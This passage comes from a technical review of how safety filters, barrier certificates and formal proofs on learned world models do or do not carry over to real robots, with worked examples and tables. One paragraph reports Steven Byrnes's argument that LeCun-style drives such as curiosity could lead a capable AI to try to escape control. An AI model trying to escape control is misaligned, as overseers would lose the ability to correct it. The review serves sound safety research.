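The error rose sharply as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away in time. Cao and Bansal then simulated a robot arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they disturbed the model by changing its time step and delaying its images, their filter had the highest success rate. The filter of Seo and colleagues had fewer failures but often stalled, because it repeatedly classified the situation as unfamiliar.

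They also ran 480 trials in which a real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When the model received images ten steps late, their filter rescued twice as many failing throws as the best of the other filters. Their safety calculation took about 40 milliseconds per step, compared with 17 to 18 for the others, but was still fast enough for a robot that acts 15 times a second. These trials replayed recorded actions, whereas a planner would have reacted to each intervention.

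Cao and Bansal acknowledge that their method is reactive and gives no formal guarantee of safety. It needs at least one observation that contradicts the model, which may come too late if the first error is a collision. It also gives no warning of a merged hazard that causes no prediction error, such as the person behind the glass door. In that case, the radius would shrink on every trip.

### Planning with calibrated safety margins

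The filters described so far check a plan that something else produced. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, build the safety margins into the planner. Their world model extends LeWorldModel and adds recent changes in the latent state to give the planner information about speed.

The safety filter uses three quantities calibrated on held-out data. The model's one-step error determines how far the real latent state may stray from the prediction. A region around the training data limits plans to latent states where the data supports the model's predictions. A safety classifier's threshold, set using images of violations, determines which latent states count as safe.

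The planner then optimises a sequence of actions together with feedback rules that correct deviations. It computes a *tube* around the planned path, which contains every latent state that the allowed errors could produce, and requires the whole tube to stay in the safe region. Without feedback, errors of up to 0.1 per step could add up to a deviation of 1 after ten steps, if errors neither grow nor shrink on their own. If feedback halves the existing deviation at every step, the total never exceeds 0.2, so the planner can pass closer to an obstacle with the same protection.

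For a plan of $T$ steps and a total failure probability of $\delta$, Nath and colleagues calibrate each step at a failure probability of $\delta/T$. Under their theorem, the latent state stays inside the tube for the whole plan with probability at least $1-\delta$. A 20-step plan with a total failure probability of 5% allows 0.25% per step, which requires at least 399 calibration transitions.

They compared their planner with their own implementation of the switching filter of Nakamura and colleagues on three simulated tasks, with 35 runs each. The table shows the share of runs that broke no safety rule.

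| Task and safety rule | Planner with tubes | Same planner without tubes | Switching filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher, keep a joint out of a range of angles | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Cube, keep the gripper below 9 cm | 94% | 31% | 0% |
| Rope, avoid an obstacle | 100% | 69% | 37% |

The comparison between the planner with and without tubes is more informative, because both versions use the same model and classifier. The switching filter scored 0% on Cube, so this version did not work there, though better training might have helped. Even 35 safe runs out of 35 are compatible with a true safety rate of only 90%. Computing a plan took 0.36 to 0.65 seconds per step, which is too slow for a robot that has to react to a person stepping into its path.

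The theorem assumes that prediction errors during a planned run resemble those in the calibration data. Nath and colleagues try to ensure this by collecting calibration data from runs with varied starts and goals, but the planner may still tend to choose action sequences that the model predicts badly. The theorem also requires error limits computed along the planned path to cover errors on the path the robot actually takes, and it uses a linear approximation for deviations between the two paths.

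The theorem covers the tube but not the safety classifier, which has its own calibrated miss rate. It also applies only to latent states, so it gives no protection against a hazard that the encoder leaves out of them.

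## Carrying a proof about the latent model over to the real system

Nath and colleagues' theorem guarantees that the latent state stays inside a tube, but a robot can still hurt someone while its latent state is inside that tube. A proof about the latent state protects people only if it also connects the latent state to the real situation. That connection can fail if the latent state moves differently from the model's prediction, or if real states with very different degrees of safety map to the same latent state.

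### When a latent barrier protects the real system

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, worked out when a control barrier function on the latent state also protects the real system. Such a function, $\phi(z)$, is non-negative on the latent states that the designer wants the system to stay in. In continuous time, the controller must keep $\phi$ from falling faster than $\eta\phi$ in the model, so the fastest allowed fall slows to zero as $\phi$ approaches zero.

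The latent-model error $\varepsilon$ is the largest difference between the real velocity of the latent state and the velocity that the model predicts:

$$\sup_{x}\left\|\frac{\partial E}{\partial x}(x)\,\dot x - f_z(E(x), u)\right\| \leq \varepsilon.$$

Here $x$ is the true state, $E$ the encoder, $f_z$ the latent dynamics and $u$ the action. If $\phi$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of latent distance, the error can make it fall at most $L\varepsilon$ faster than the model predicts. On the real system, therefore,

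$$\frac{d}{dt}\phi(E(x)) \geq -\eta\,\phi(E(x)) - L\varepsilon.$$

When $\phi$ has dropped to $-L\varepsilon/\eta$, the right-hand side is zero and $\phi$ cannot drop further, so a real system that starts with $\phi(E(x)) \geq -L\varepsilon/\eta$ always satisfies this inequality. The same margin holds in discrete time.

We cannot conclude anything about harm from this until we know which latent states are safe. Lutkus and colleagues define the latent safe set as all latent states that no unsafe real state maps to. Their theorem requires this set to contain every latent state where $\phi \geq -L\varepsilon/\eta$, including those where $\phi$ is slightly negative.

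The demonstration uses two vehicles that must stay at least 4.5 units apart. One drives in a straight line at constant speed, and the controller steers the other. The true state has six numbers, a position and heading for each vehicle. The encoder reduces these to three, the relative position of the vehicles and the heading of the controlled one. An unmodelled disturbance can push the controlled vehicle at a speed of up to 1, so $\varepsilon = 1$. With $L = 1$ and $\eta = 2$, the margin is 0.5, so the barrier must enforce a distance of 5. In a simulation where the disturbance always pushed the vehicles together, the controlled vehicle reached its goal without coming closer than 4.5 units to the other.

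The proof works because the distance between the vehicles depends only on numbers that the encoder keeps, so no fiber contains both safe and unsafe states. Lutkus and colleagues chose this encoder by hand. They also trained an encoder for a cart that balances a pole, but could only estimate its error and the other constants on a grid of sampled points. They acknowledge that these estimates do not rigorously verify the system.

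Suppose the delivery robot's state is unsafe when the robot is pushing into a person. That can happen only in the doorway, so the doorway's latent state lies outside the latent safe set, and the theorem covers only controllers that never use the door. The earlier proof, which found no latent state with a score above 0.5, did not exclude the doorway in this way because it used a classifier to determine which latent states were safe.

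### An exact model for which no certificate exists

What happens when an encoder leaves the latent safe set empty? Mootz and colleagues, in the paper that contains the two cart runs, constructed a system for which no proof on the latent state is possible, although the latent model is perfect. It has two variables:

$$\dot x_1 = c\,x_2 + u \quad\text{and}\quad \dot x_2 = -a\,x_2 + b\,x_1.$$

The encoder $E$ keeps only $x_1$, so the latent state is $z = x_1$. The function $h(x) = (1 - x_1) - \ell x_2$ measures true safety and is non-negative on safe states. Here, a certificate is a function $\phi$ of the latent state that never overstates true safety, meaning $\phi(E(x)) \leq h(x)$ for every reachable state $x$.

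If $c = 0$, $x_2$ has no influence on $x_1$, and the latent model $\dot z = u$ is exact. If $a$ is also negative, $x_2$ grows by itself. Suppose $a = -1$, $\ell = 0.5$, and the controller does nothing while $x_1$ is 0. If $x_2$ starts at 0, it remains there and true safety stays at 1. If it starts at 0.01, it grows as $0.01e^{t}$, and true safety turns negative after about 5.3 time units and reaches about −109 after 10.

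The latent state and the action are both 0 throughout both runs. The obvious latent barrier, $1 - z$, stays at 1 and satisfies the barrier condition for every rate $\eta$. But neither it nor any other function of the latent state can be a certificate, because such a function has a single value at $z = 0$, and true safety in the second run eventually falls below that value, whatever it is.

A monitor that sees only past and present latent states and actions cannot detect the failure either, because these are the same in the safe and unsafe runs. The model's prediction error is exactly zero in both, so an ensemble or an error-based safety margin would not help. Fixing the problem requires changing what the encoder keeps, or adding a sensor if the encoder never received $x_2$.

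The theorem of Lutkus and colleagues is still true, but it doesn't apply here because the latent safe set is empty. Every latent state also corresponds to some real state in which $x_2$ is large enough to be unsafe.

Three properties of $x_2$ together cause the failure. The latent state never reveals it, it grows without bound, and true safety falls without limit as it grows. Changing any one of them makes some protection possible:

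- If $c$ is not zero, $x_2$ affects how the latent state moves, and a program can recover it as $(\dot z - u)/c$. With $c = 0.01$, however, an error of 0.001 in the measured velocity becomes an error of 0.1 in $x_2$.
- If $a$ is positive, $x_2$ stays within a limited range as long as $x_1$ does.
- If the harm levels off, a cautious certificate exists. With $h = (1 - x_1) - 0.5\tanh(x_2)$, the hidden variable can never reduce safety by more than 0.5, so $\phi(z) = 0.5 - z$ is a valid certificate even though $x_2$ still grows unnoticed.

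The construction proves that such failures can occur but does not show that they are common in trained models. A neural encoder may keep a little information about the hidden variable in the latent state. Mootz and colleagues leave open how quickly and reliably a program could then recover the variable.

### The transfer bound

When true safety cannot fall without limit across a fiber, Mootz and colleagues derive a guarantee with a separate margin for each way the proof can fail. They choose one reference state $x_z$ on each fiber and define the *fiber defect* as the largest drop in true safety from that state to any other reachable state on the same fiber:

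$$D(z) = \sup_{x}\,\left(h(x_z) - h(x)\right).$$

States that are safer than the reference do not count against the encoder.

Their bound has three conditions. The latent barrier $\phi$ must satisfy the barrier condition in the model, the fiber defect must have a finite maximum $\bar D$ over all reachable fibers, and $\phi(z)$ must not exceed the true safety of the reference state. The proof then takes only a few steps. The latent-model error can push the barrier down to $-L\varepsilon/\eta$ and no further, as in the work of Lutkus and colleagues. The real state lies somewhere on the fiber of $z$, so its safety is at least $h(x_z) - D(z)$. Since $h(x_z)$ is at least $\phi(z)$,

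$$h(x) \;\geq\; \phi(z) - D(z) \;\geq\; -\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{\eta} + \bar D\right).$$

For the two-variable system, Mootz and colleagues set $b = 1$, $c = 0$ and $\ell = 0.5$, and let $x_2$ start anywhere between −0.5 and 0.8. They kept the action at zero and the latent state at 0.5, so the barrier $1 - z$ is 0.5.

With $a = 0.8$, the hidden variable settles at $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$, so it never exceeds its largest starting value, 0.8. If the reference state has $x_2 = 0$, its true safety is 0.5, and the true safety of the worst state on the fiber is lower by $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$. The bound therefore gives a floor of $0.5 - 0.4 = 0.1$. This floor is exact, because a run that starts at $x_2 = 0.8$ begins with a true safety of 0.1.

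Reducing $a$ lets the hidden variable drift further. The latent-model error is zero in every row below, and only the true danger changes.

| Decay rate $a$ of the hidden variable | Largest hidden value | Latent barrier | Fiber defect | Floor on true safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | −2 |
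| 0 or below | No limit | 0.5 | Infinite | None |

A negative floor limits how unsafe the real system can become but does not guarantee safety. To guarantee it, the designer has to subtract the margins $L\varepsilon/\eta + \bar D$ from the barrier that the filter enforces, then check that the shifted barrier still satisfies the barrier condition in the model. In the example with $a = 0.8$, the filter would have to keep $z$ at or below 0.6 instead of 1. At $z = 0.6$ and $x_2 = 0.8$, true safety is exactly zero.

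Computing the defect exactly requires knowing every reachable state on the fiber. Mootz and colleagues also give a bound that requires knowing only how fast differences in the hidden variables shrink, the range of their starting values, and the strength of whatever drives them. For $a = 0.8$ the bound is 1.425, more than three times the true defect. The floor would then be −0.925, so a designer who relied on this bound could not tell that the system is safe.

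### Hidden variables that safety does not depend on

For linear systems, Mootz and colleagues identify exactly which discarded information rules out a certificate. The system is $\dot x = Ax + Bu$, with latent state $z = Cx$. Some directions of the true state never affect the latent state, now or later, and some of these are unstable, meaning that any deviation along them grows. A safety function $h$ that is linear (plus a constant) is *safety-detectable* if it does not change along any of these hidden, growing directions.

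In the two-variable system with $c = 0$ and $a = -1$, the only hidden, growing direction is that of $x_2$. The safety function $1 - x_1$ does not depend on $x_2$, so it is safety-detectable even though $x_2$ grows without bound. The function $1 - x_1 - 0.5x_2$ is not safety-detectable because it depends on $x_2$.

Mootz and colleagues prove that safety-detectability makes the fiber defect finite if the part of the state that affects the latent state stays bounded and the starting states lie in a bounded region. Every barrier that meets the other conditions of the transfer bound then carries over with a finite margin. Without safety-detectability, no continuous certificate exists, except in degenerate cases such as a system that becomes safer without limit whatever happens. Giving the controller a memory of past latent states doesn't change either result.

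A designer can check the condition with standard matrix calculations before training a controller or a barrier. It is weaker than the condition of Toso and colleagues, whose encoder must keep every unstable direction because their controller has to stabilise the whole system.

The result excludes hidden variables that neither grow nor shrink on their own, such as the cart's position and speed, which the pole-only encoder drops. A cart that rolls at constant speed under an upright pole eventually leaves the track. True safety has no lower bound over the real states that the encoder maps to the same latent state, so no certificate exists. For general nonlinear systems, the paper gives only a sufficient condition, that differences between hidden variables shrink at a steady rate.

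### Thirty pairs of cart-and-pole encoders

Mootz and colleagues then tested whether the two margins distinguish good trained encoders from bad ones. Using 40 recorded runs of an expert controller, they trained 30 matched pairs of small neural encoders that compress the cart and pole's four state variables into two numbers. Each encoder's latent state had to support linear prediction of its own motion and linear imitation of the expert's actions. One encoder in each pair also had a *safety-readout* loss, which required a linear function of the latent state to recover the cart's position.

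The comparison excludes one plain encoder because the cart left the track when that encoder's own controller drove it. With the other 59 encoders, the cart stayed on the track in every test.

| Measure | Plain encoders | With safety readout |
|---|---|---|
| Error in recovering the cart's position | 0.139 m | 0.006 m |
| Latent-model error, mean | 0.96 | 1.29 |
| Margin for latent-model error, mean | 0.195 | 0.345 |
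| Estimated fiber defect, median | 0.803 | 0.032 |
| Encoders with a usable region | 0 of 29 | 29 of 30 |

An encoder has a usable region, meaning latent states where the bound would imply safety, if the barrier's largest value exceeds the sum of the two margins. The barrier, built from the recovered cart position, is at most 1. For a typical plain encoder, the margins add up to about $0.195 + 0.803 = 0.998$, which leaves almost no room below the barrier's maximum. With the safety readout, they add up to about 0.38.

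The plain encoders had a lower average latent-model error than the other group, although the ranges overlapped, so comparing the encoders by that error alone would, if anything, have favoured the plain ones. The ranges of estimated fiber defect did not overlap. In the worst pairs of recorded states for the plain encoders, the two latent states were nearly identical, but the cart was near the centre of the track in one state and about 1.5 metres away in the other. The track ends 2 metres from the centre.

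Encoders with the safety readout copied the expert as well as plain encoders did. The count of 29 out of 30 depends on the rate $\eta$, which the designer chooses. The number of safety-readout encoders with a usable region was 3 at a rate of 1, 19 at 2, 29 at 4 (the rate used in the table) and 30 at 8. No plain encoder had a usable region at any of these rates.

These counts do not measure how safely the encoders behaved, because all 59 behaved safely. The excluded encoder shows most clearly what a large defect can mean in practice. Its estimated defect was 0.75, but its barrier never exceeded 0.28 and was still at 0.26 in the run where the cart reached the end of the track.

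Mootz and colleagues computed both margins from samples, so even the results for the 29 usable regions are estimates, not proofs. Their encoders received the true state, whereas a robot's world model takes images as input and usually keeps a memory. Neither the theorem nor the experiment covers encoders with a memory.

### Checking every state the system might be in

Even without merged states, noisy sensors may leave the system's true state uncertain. *From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the barrier on every state consistent with the measurements and uses the lowest value.

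One method describes the possible states by a zonotope, a shape with a centre and a list of directions in which the true state may deviate from it. It passes the whole shape through the encoder, enlarging it where necessary so that it still contains every possible latent state. For a linear barrier, the lowest value over the shape is the value at the centre minus the sum of the largest drops along each direction. If the centre has a barrier value of 0.10 and two directions can lower it by 0.06 and 0.08, the lowest value is −0.04, so the shape fails a check that the centre alone would pass.

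In the test, a simulated quadrotor with a load hanging from a rod had to fly through a gate without either part touching the frame. The encoder compressed 16 state variables to eight, and its training included hand-written safety quantities such as the clearance on each side. The quadrotor got through without a collision in all five runs when the controller used the lowest value, in one of five when it used the centre, and in two of five with a fixed safety margin. Five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate of about 50%.

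A fixed margin did poorly because the uncertainty lowered some barriers up to 12 times as much as others. In 4.1% of evaluations, the state at the centre of the range of possible states passed the safety check, but another possible state failed it.

Wu and colleagues do not claim a proof for the real system. Near the gate, the largest latent-model error in 547 validation steps was 2.46. For the vertical clearance, the controller allowed for an error of 0.36, which 99.5% of the measured errors stayed below, but covering the worst case would have required an allowance of about 2.69. The theorem requires the worst-case allowance, and the remaining margin was negative for all three barriers.

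Mootz and colleagues point out that better sensors would shrink Wu's set of possible states but not change the fibers. If the encoder drops the cart's position, even a perfect measurement of that position does not improve the barrier.

### Temporal rules in the latent space of an autoencoder

A barrier expresses the rule that the system must stay in a region, but engineers often need rules about the order of events, such as "reach the office and touch nobody on the way". Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, and a *model checker* is a program that tests a rule against every possible behaviour of a finite model. *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) presents a method that makes such a check on the latent state valid for the real system.

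In a compressed system, a latent state may have more than one possible next state. If a collision did stop the delivery robot in the doorway, the same actions from the corridor's latent state would lead either to the office or to a robot stuck in the doorway. Reed and colleagues therefore learn a *set* of possible next latent states for each latent state. They use Gaussian process regression, a statistical method that also gives bounds on its error.

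One method divides the latent space into cells and connects each cell to every cell the real system might reach from it. A cell passes only if every path that starts there reaches the goal and avoids the unsafe cells. If a cell passes, every real state that the encoder maps to it is safe too.

For the proof to carry over, the unsafe cells must include every latent state that an unsafe real state maps to. That region is hard to compute for an ordinary neural network. Reed and colleagues restrict the encoder to a convex architecture in which the edge of a mapped region always comes from the edge of the original region, so sampling the original edge is enough to enclose the mapped region reliably. The restriction also makes each fiber (the set of real states that map to one latent state) a single connected piece, which keeps the sets of next states manageable.

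Reported results cover several systems, including a 26-dimensional one controlled by a neural network. The guarantee assumes a deterministic system with a fully observable state, convex unsafe regions, and a known limit on how irregular the dynamics are. That limit is hard to establish when the dynamics are unknown. The method also has to train the encoder from the start, so it cannot fix one that has already been trained.

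A poor encoder makes the checker reject safe plans. If fibers are wide, each cell leads to many others, and soon every path might touch an unsafe cell. In the glass door example, the doorway would count as unsafe, and the checker would approve only the detour. The training loss therefore favors encoders that keep the next latent state within a small ball.

### Abstractions that keep safety labels

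A designer can also guarantee that failures and non-failures never share a latent state by writing the failure label into the latent state itself. *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez, 2021) compresses the environment into a finite number of latent states, each a short string of bits, and reserves some of those bits for true labels such as "unsafe". An encoder based on reward alone, as in reward-based bisimulation, does not give this guarantee when the reward does not reflect the harm.

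This removes the false assurance in the delivery robot example. Suppose a contact sensor supplies the label "collision". The doorway then has two latent states, one with a collision and one without. The corridor still has only one, because nobody has been hit yet. A correct model predicts that driving through the door leads to a collision with probability 0.1, and a model checker computes an 88% chance of at least one collision in 20 trips.

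The merged scenes also become visible in the model's error. Delgrange and colleagues measure the latent dynamics by averaging, over $T$ recorded steps, the probability that the model gave to anything other than what happened:

$$\hat L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\left[1 - \bar P(z_{t+1}\mid z_t, a_t)\right].$$

When the robot drives at the door, the loss is 0.9 on the one trip in ten when a person is there and 0.1 on the others. The average is 0.18, compared with zero without the label. A loss of 0.18 does not prove that the encoder merged different states, because a truly random event with a probability of 0.1 would produce the same number. The robot still cannot tell which trips are dangerous, since the label records a collision only after it has happened.

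Delgrange and colleagues use the measured loss to limit how far a verified probability can be from the real one. They consider the discounted probability of reaching a failure, which counts a failure after $k$ steps as $\gamma^k$ of a failure, with $\gamma$ below 1. Averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits, the latent and real values differ by at most

$$\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,L,$$

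where $L$ is the true loss. To know the loss to within 0.01 with 95% confidence, their formula requires about 22,000 recorded steps. (Conformal calibration, by contrast, bounds how often a threshold lets hazards through.) The policy that the bound covers is not the original neural network but a simplified copy that acts on the latent states.

Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, introduced a training method that learns such models up to ten times faster. They then computed the probability of failure for five standard control tasks with a discount factor of 0.99, which makes $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ equal to 99. The third column of this table shows their reported losses multiplied by 99.

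| Task | Loss of the latent dynamics | Largest possible gap, from the 2021 bound | Verified discounted failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.40 | 40 | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 0.38 | 38 | 0 |
| Acrobot | 0.65 | 64 | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 0.13 | 13 | 0.070 |
| Pendulum | 0.54 | 53 | 0.035 |

A probability cannot be off by more than 1, so a bound of 13 or more provides no information. The latent values may still be close to the real ones, but the bound does not show it. The loss would have to be about 0.001 for the bound to limit the gap to 0.1.

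The bound is also an average, so a rare hazard contributes little to it. The 2021 paper has a second bound for two real states that share a latent state, but it weakens as the policy visits either state less often. If the policy visits each on one step in a thousand, the second bound is 2,000 times the one above.

### Rules that hold because nothing is ever hazardous

The verified failure probability for MountainCar, where a car has to get up a hill, is 0. The verifier would give this result if the policy always reached the top in the latent model, but also if the latent model could not fail under any policy.

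People who verify computer hardware and software have known about this problem since the 1990s. *LASA* (2025), a paper on checking the security of chips, gives the example of a rule that a grant eventually follows every request. A system that never receives a request satisfies this rule, but that doesn't show how it would handle one. Engineers say that such a system satisfies the rule *vacuously*. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) explains that most early methods for detecting vacuity used a definition by Beer and colleagues, who described the problem in 1997. Under that definition, a rule holds vacuously if some part of it makes no difference to the result.

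*Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) tests whether part of a rule is redundant by replacing that part with "false" and checking the rule again. In its example, the rule requires that, at some moment in the first ten seconds, a vehicle's speed either exceeds 100 or exceeds 80 within the following ten seconds. Any vehicle that exceeds 100 also exceeds 80, so deleting the first condition has no effect.

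The test usually takes little compute. According to a theorem that *LASA* cites, it takes at most about as long as one extra run of the model checker for each part of the rule, though some rules that repeat the same part are much harder to test. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software agents, reports that commercial model checkers now include vacuity checking as a standard step, while the hand-written checks around most agents have no equivalent.

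A learned safety check can be vacuous in the same way. With the glass door classifier and its threshold of 0.5, the rule "whenever the latent state is hazardous, the backup policy takes over" holds because no latent state scores above 0.1, so none is ever classified as hazardous. Replacing "the backup policy takes over" with "false" turns the rule into "the latent state is never hazardous", which also holds, so the original proof gives no information about the backup policy.

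The plain rule "the latent state is never hazardous" needs a different test, because a good filter should make it true. The designer has to find out whether the filter prevents the hazard or whether the latent model cannot represent one. This takes three steps:

1. Encode observations from real failures and confirm that the check counts the resulting latent states as hazardous.
2. Switch the filter off, allow every action, and search for a path in the latent model from an ordinary starting state to a hazardous one. Replaying the actions from recorded failures is a quick way to begin.
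3. Switch the filter back on and repeat the proof.

If the first step fails, the encoder has merged the hazard with something harmless, or the classifier does not recognise it. If only the second fails, the latent dynamics are at fault, as would happen with the simulated car of Seo and colleagues, where the model predicted that the car would jump out of the rectangle it had driven into. For MountainCar, the second step would be to check that a policy of leaving the engine off has a high failure probability in the latent model.

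The merged delivery robot fails the first step at a threshold of 0.5. At 0.05 it passes, because the doorway then counts as hazardous and the robot can reach it, but the filter blocks every passage. The designer must therefore also confirm that the certified region is not empty and that the robot can do its job inside it. The plain cart-and-pole encoders would fail that test.

Testing a safety check on one reachable hazard is not enough, because the check may detect that hazard and miss another. In the two-variable system, a controller can push $x_1$ above 1, and the barrier $1 - z$ then correctly turns negative. A designer who tested only that failure would conclude that the check works. If the designer also encodes a failure that $x_2$ caused while $x_1$ was 0.5, the barrier is 0.5 instead of negative, and the test fails at the first step.

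## Judging what a model-based safety claim rests on

Every proposal to make AI systems safe with a world model needs a link between the model's variables and real injuries. The main proposals differ in how they would build that link and who would check it.

### Guardrail costs in a planner

Yann LeCun argued in a 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, that machines should choose their actions by planning with a learned world model. One part of the planner's objective would represent the task and another would represent safety. LeCun (2024) summed up the aim as systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning."

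In the lecture slides for LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, every predicted state has a guardrail cost and only the final one has a task cost. With $G$ for the guardrail cost and $C$ for the task cost, the planner solves

$$\min_{a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}} \; C(\hat z_T) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} G(\hat z_t).$$

A planner with guardrails can reject an action it has never tried because the predicted result is bad. LeCun contrasts this with agents built on language models, which in his view map a situation straight to an action and cannot predict its effects.

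He also calls the guardrails safety constraints, which are stricter than costs. A constraint rules out any plan that violates it, whereas a large enough gain on the task can outweigh a finite cost. A reviewer should find out which one a system uses.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to build such systems at a startup, AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion, according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026). On its website, AMI Labs promises agents that plan "subject to safety guardrails" in areas such as robotics, industrial process control and health care. It also says its world models will ignore unpredictable details.

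Those two aims can conflict. A worker who may step out from behind a rack is hard to predict but very relevant. If the encoder drops the worker, $G$ has the same value whether or not they are there, because it receives only the latent state. LeCun's slides also propose a hierarchy of models in which higher levels look further ahead in less detail, and each level has its own guardrail. A high-level model that represents only which aisles are open could send a robot down a crowded one without triggering that level's guardrail. The lower level would then have to account for every person in the aisle.

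Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, raises a different objection, about what the cost contains. In the 2022 paper, a built-in module called the intrinsic cost works somewhat like pain and pleasure in animals, and LeCun wants it to be "immutable and not subject to learning". In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes accepts that the architecture might lead to controllable AI. But he argues that nobody knows how to write an intrinsic cost that would give us good reason to expect a highly capable machine to stay under control or care about people. He thinks the drives the paper sketches, such as curiosity, could produce a machine that tries to escape control. A reply by another writer, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the architecture that might solve these problems.

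Byrnes discusses machines of roughly human ability. The designer of a warehouse robot has an easier task, because "do not hit anyone" is simpler to specify than "care about people". But making the cost function immutable doesn't solve the designer's problem either. Suppose the function penalises small values of the seventh latent number, which encodes the distance to the nearest person. After the team retrains the encoder, that number may encode the height of the load instead, and the unchanged function would no longer penalise getting close to people.

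Evidence on whether predicted consequences make good guardrails is mixed. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested giving a world model's predictions increasing influence over which actions an agent could take. Safety did not improve steadily as that influence grew. Constraining actions with the predictions sometimes helped, but the benefit varied between models and environments, some agents completed fewer tasks, and compute use rose substantially. The agents were language models, so the result may not carry over to a robot with a latent planner.

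Penalising expected harm during training is weaker still. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), keeping expected harm below a limit does not guarantee that any individual run is safe. A limit of one collision per 1,000 trips, for instance, permits a policy that always hits someone in a situation it meets on one trip in 1,000.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes to establish safety by proof. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Other people can then check the proof. The paper argues that, above some level of risk or capability, developers should have to show that their systems are safe, as the operators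 of critical infrastructure do.

The physicist Max Tegmark would require quantitative safety bounds for advanced AI by law. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he compares AI without such bounds to a drug without them, which no company may sell. He describes how his team extracted the algorithm from a neural network that had learned to add, wrote it as a Python program and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. The proof needed no model of the physical world because the specification was arithmetic.

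The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on *Safeguarded AI*, a programme in this spirit. When the programme began in 2024, ARIA planned to show that AI could control physical systems under mathematical guarantees, then build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies its actions. ARIA has since dropped much of that plan.

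In late 2025, ARIA stopped a planned phase of machine-learning research. David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, told ARIA (2025) that he would probably have selected no team, because he expected ordinary AI progress to supply many of the needed capabilities. ARIA also cancelled a second funding call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It is now funding eight projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help prove software and hardware secure. The programme ends in late 2027.

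In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann attributes the change to AI advancing faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers becoming less likely. Neither reason implies that guarantees for physical systems are impossible, so the change is weak evidence against them. But it makes the programme unlikely to produce much evidence about robots soon, although "Robotics in human environments" remains on its list of possible applications and the existing physical projects will run to their scheduled end.

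Critics doubt that the world model can be good enough. Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of symbolic rules for a proof to start from. Even with such rules, he argues, verifiers would rarely have accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees. A speaker at the research organisation FAR.AI made a similar point in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, saying that modelling what a molecule does in the human body would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. He welcomed using AI to write verified software but did not consider it a substitute for other AI safety work.

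Defenders of formal methods concede that engineers rarely use them today, but argue that AI will bring much stronger adversaries, making proofs more valuable, and that AI systems will get better at mathematics, making proofs easier to produce. Ammann cites a research programme by the US defence agency DARPA in which formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Those proofs concerned the software and did not show that the helicopter would stay in the air. Chip designers, who have used formal verification for decades, prove small parts of a design correct and still test the whole with random inputs.

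### The link to physical harm, and who checks it

Both proposals need variables that correspond to real harm. In LeCun's design the variables are learned, so experiments like the ones with probes and paired scenes have to show what they mean. In the design of Dalrymple and colleagues, people can write the variables down, and a reader can see that $d$ stands for the distance to a worker. Someone still has to show that the value of $d$ matches the actual distance. If the verifier works on a learned latent model, experiments have to show what its variables mean, as with LeCun's planner.

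The verifier cannot check this link, because it receives only the model and the specification. Ammann acknowledges that, as AI takes over the work of proving, trust concentrates "into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people then have to audit. She adds that anyone who receives a proof needs good reason to believe that it concerns the system in front of them. Her programme would also compare incoming observations with the mathematical model while the system runs. Like other checks on prediction errors, this would miss a hazardous state that the latent space does not distinguish from safe ones.

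A narrow domain can make the link much easier to check. To keep a robot from driving into a worker, a designer needs only a limit on how fast people walk, not a theory of human behaviour. Suppose a robot moves at 1.5 metres per second, needs 0.2 seconds to react and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared. It travels 0.3 metres before braking and 0.75 metres while braking, and stops after 1.2 seconds. In that time, a worker walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.92 metres, so the robot has to start reacting when the worker is about 3 metres away.

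Ordinary instruments can measure each of these quantities. Dickson's concern about starting conditions still applies here, though his concern about biology hardly matters. On a wet patch where the brakes achieve only 0.5 metres per second squared, the required distance rises to about 7.7 metres. The calculation also assumes that the robot detects every worker at 3 metres, which again depends on sensors and encoders.

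Even in this narrow domain, the robot would have to slow to about half a metre per second where racks block its view beyond 1 metre. That may be acceptable in a warehouse, but a general-purpose household robot would have few such simple limits to rely on. Supporters and critics of formal proofs therefore disagree partly because they have different systems in mind.

### Hazards that the latent state contains but nobody hears about

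Even when the encoder represents hazardous and safe states differently, the people relying on the model may never learn that a state is hazardous. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021).

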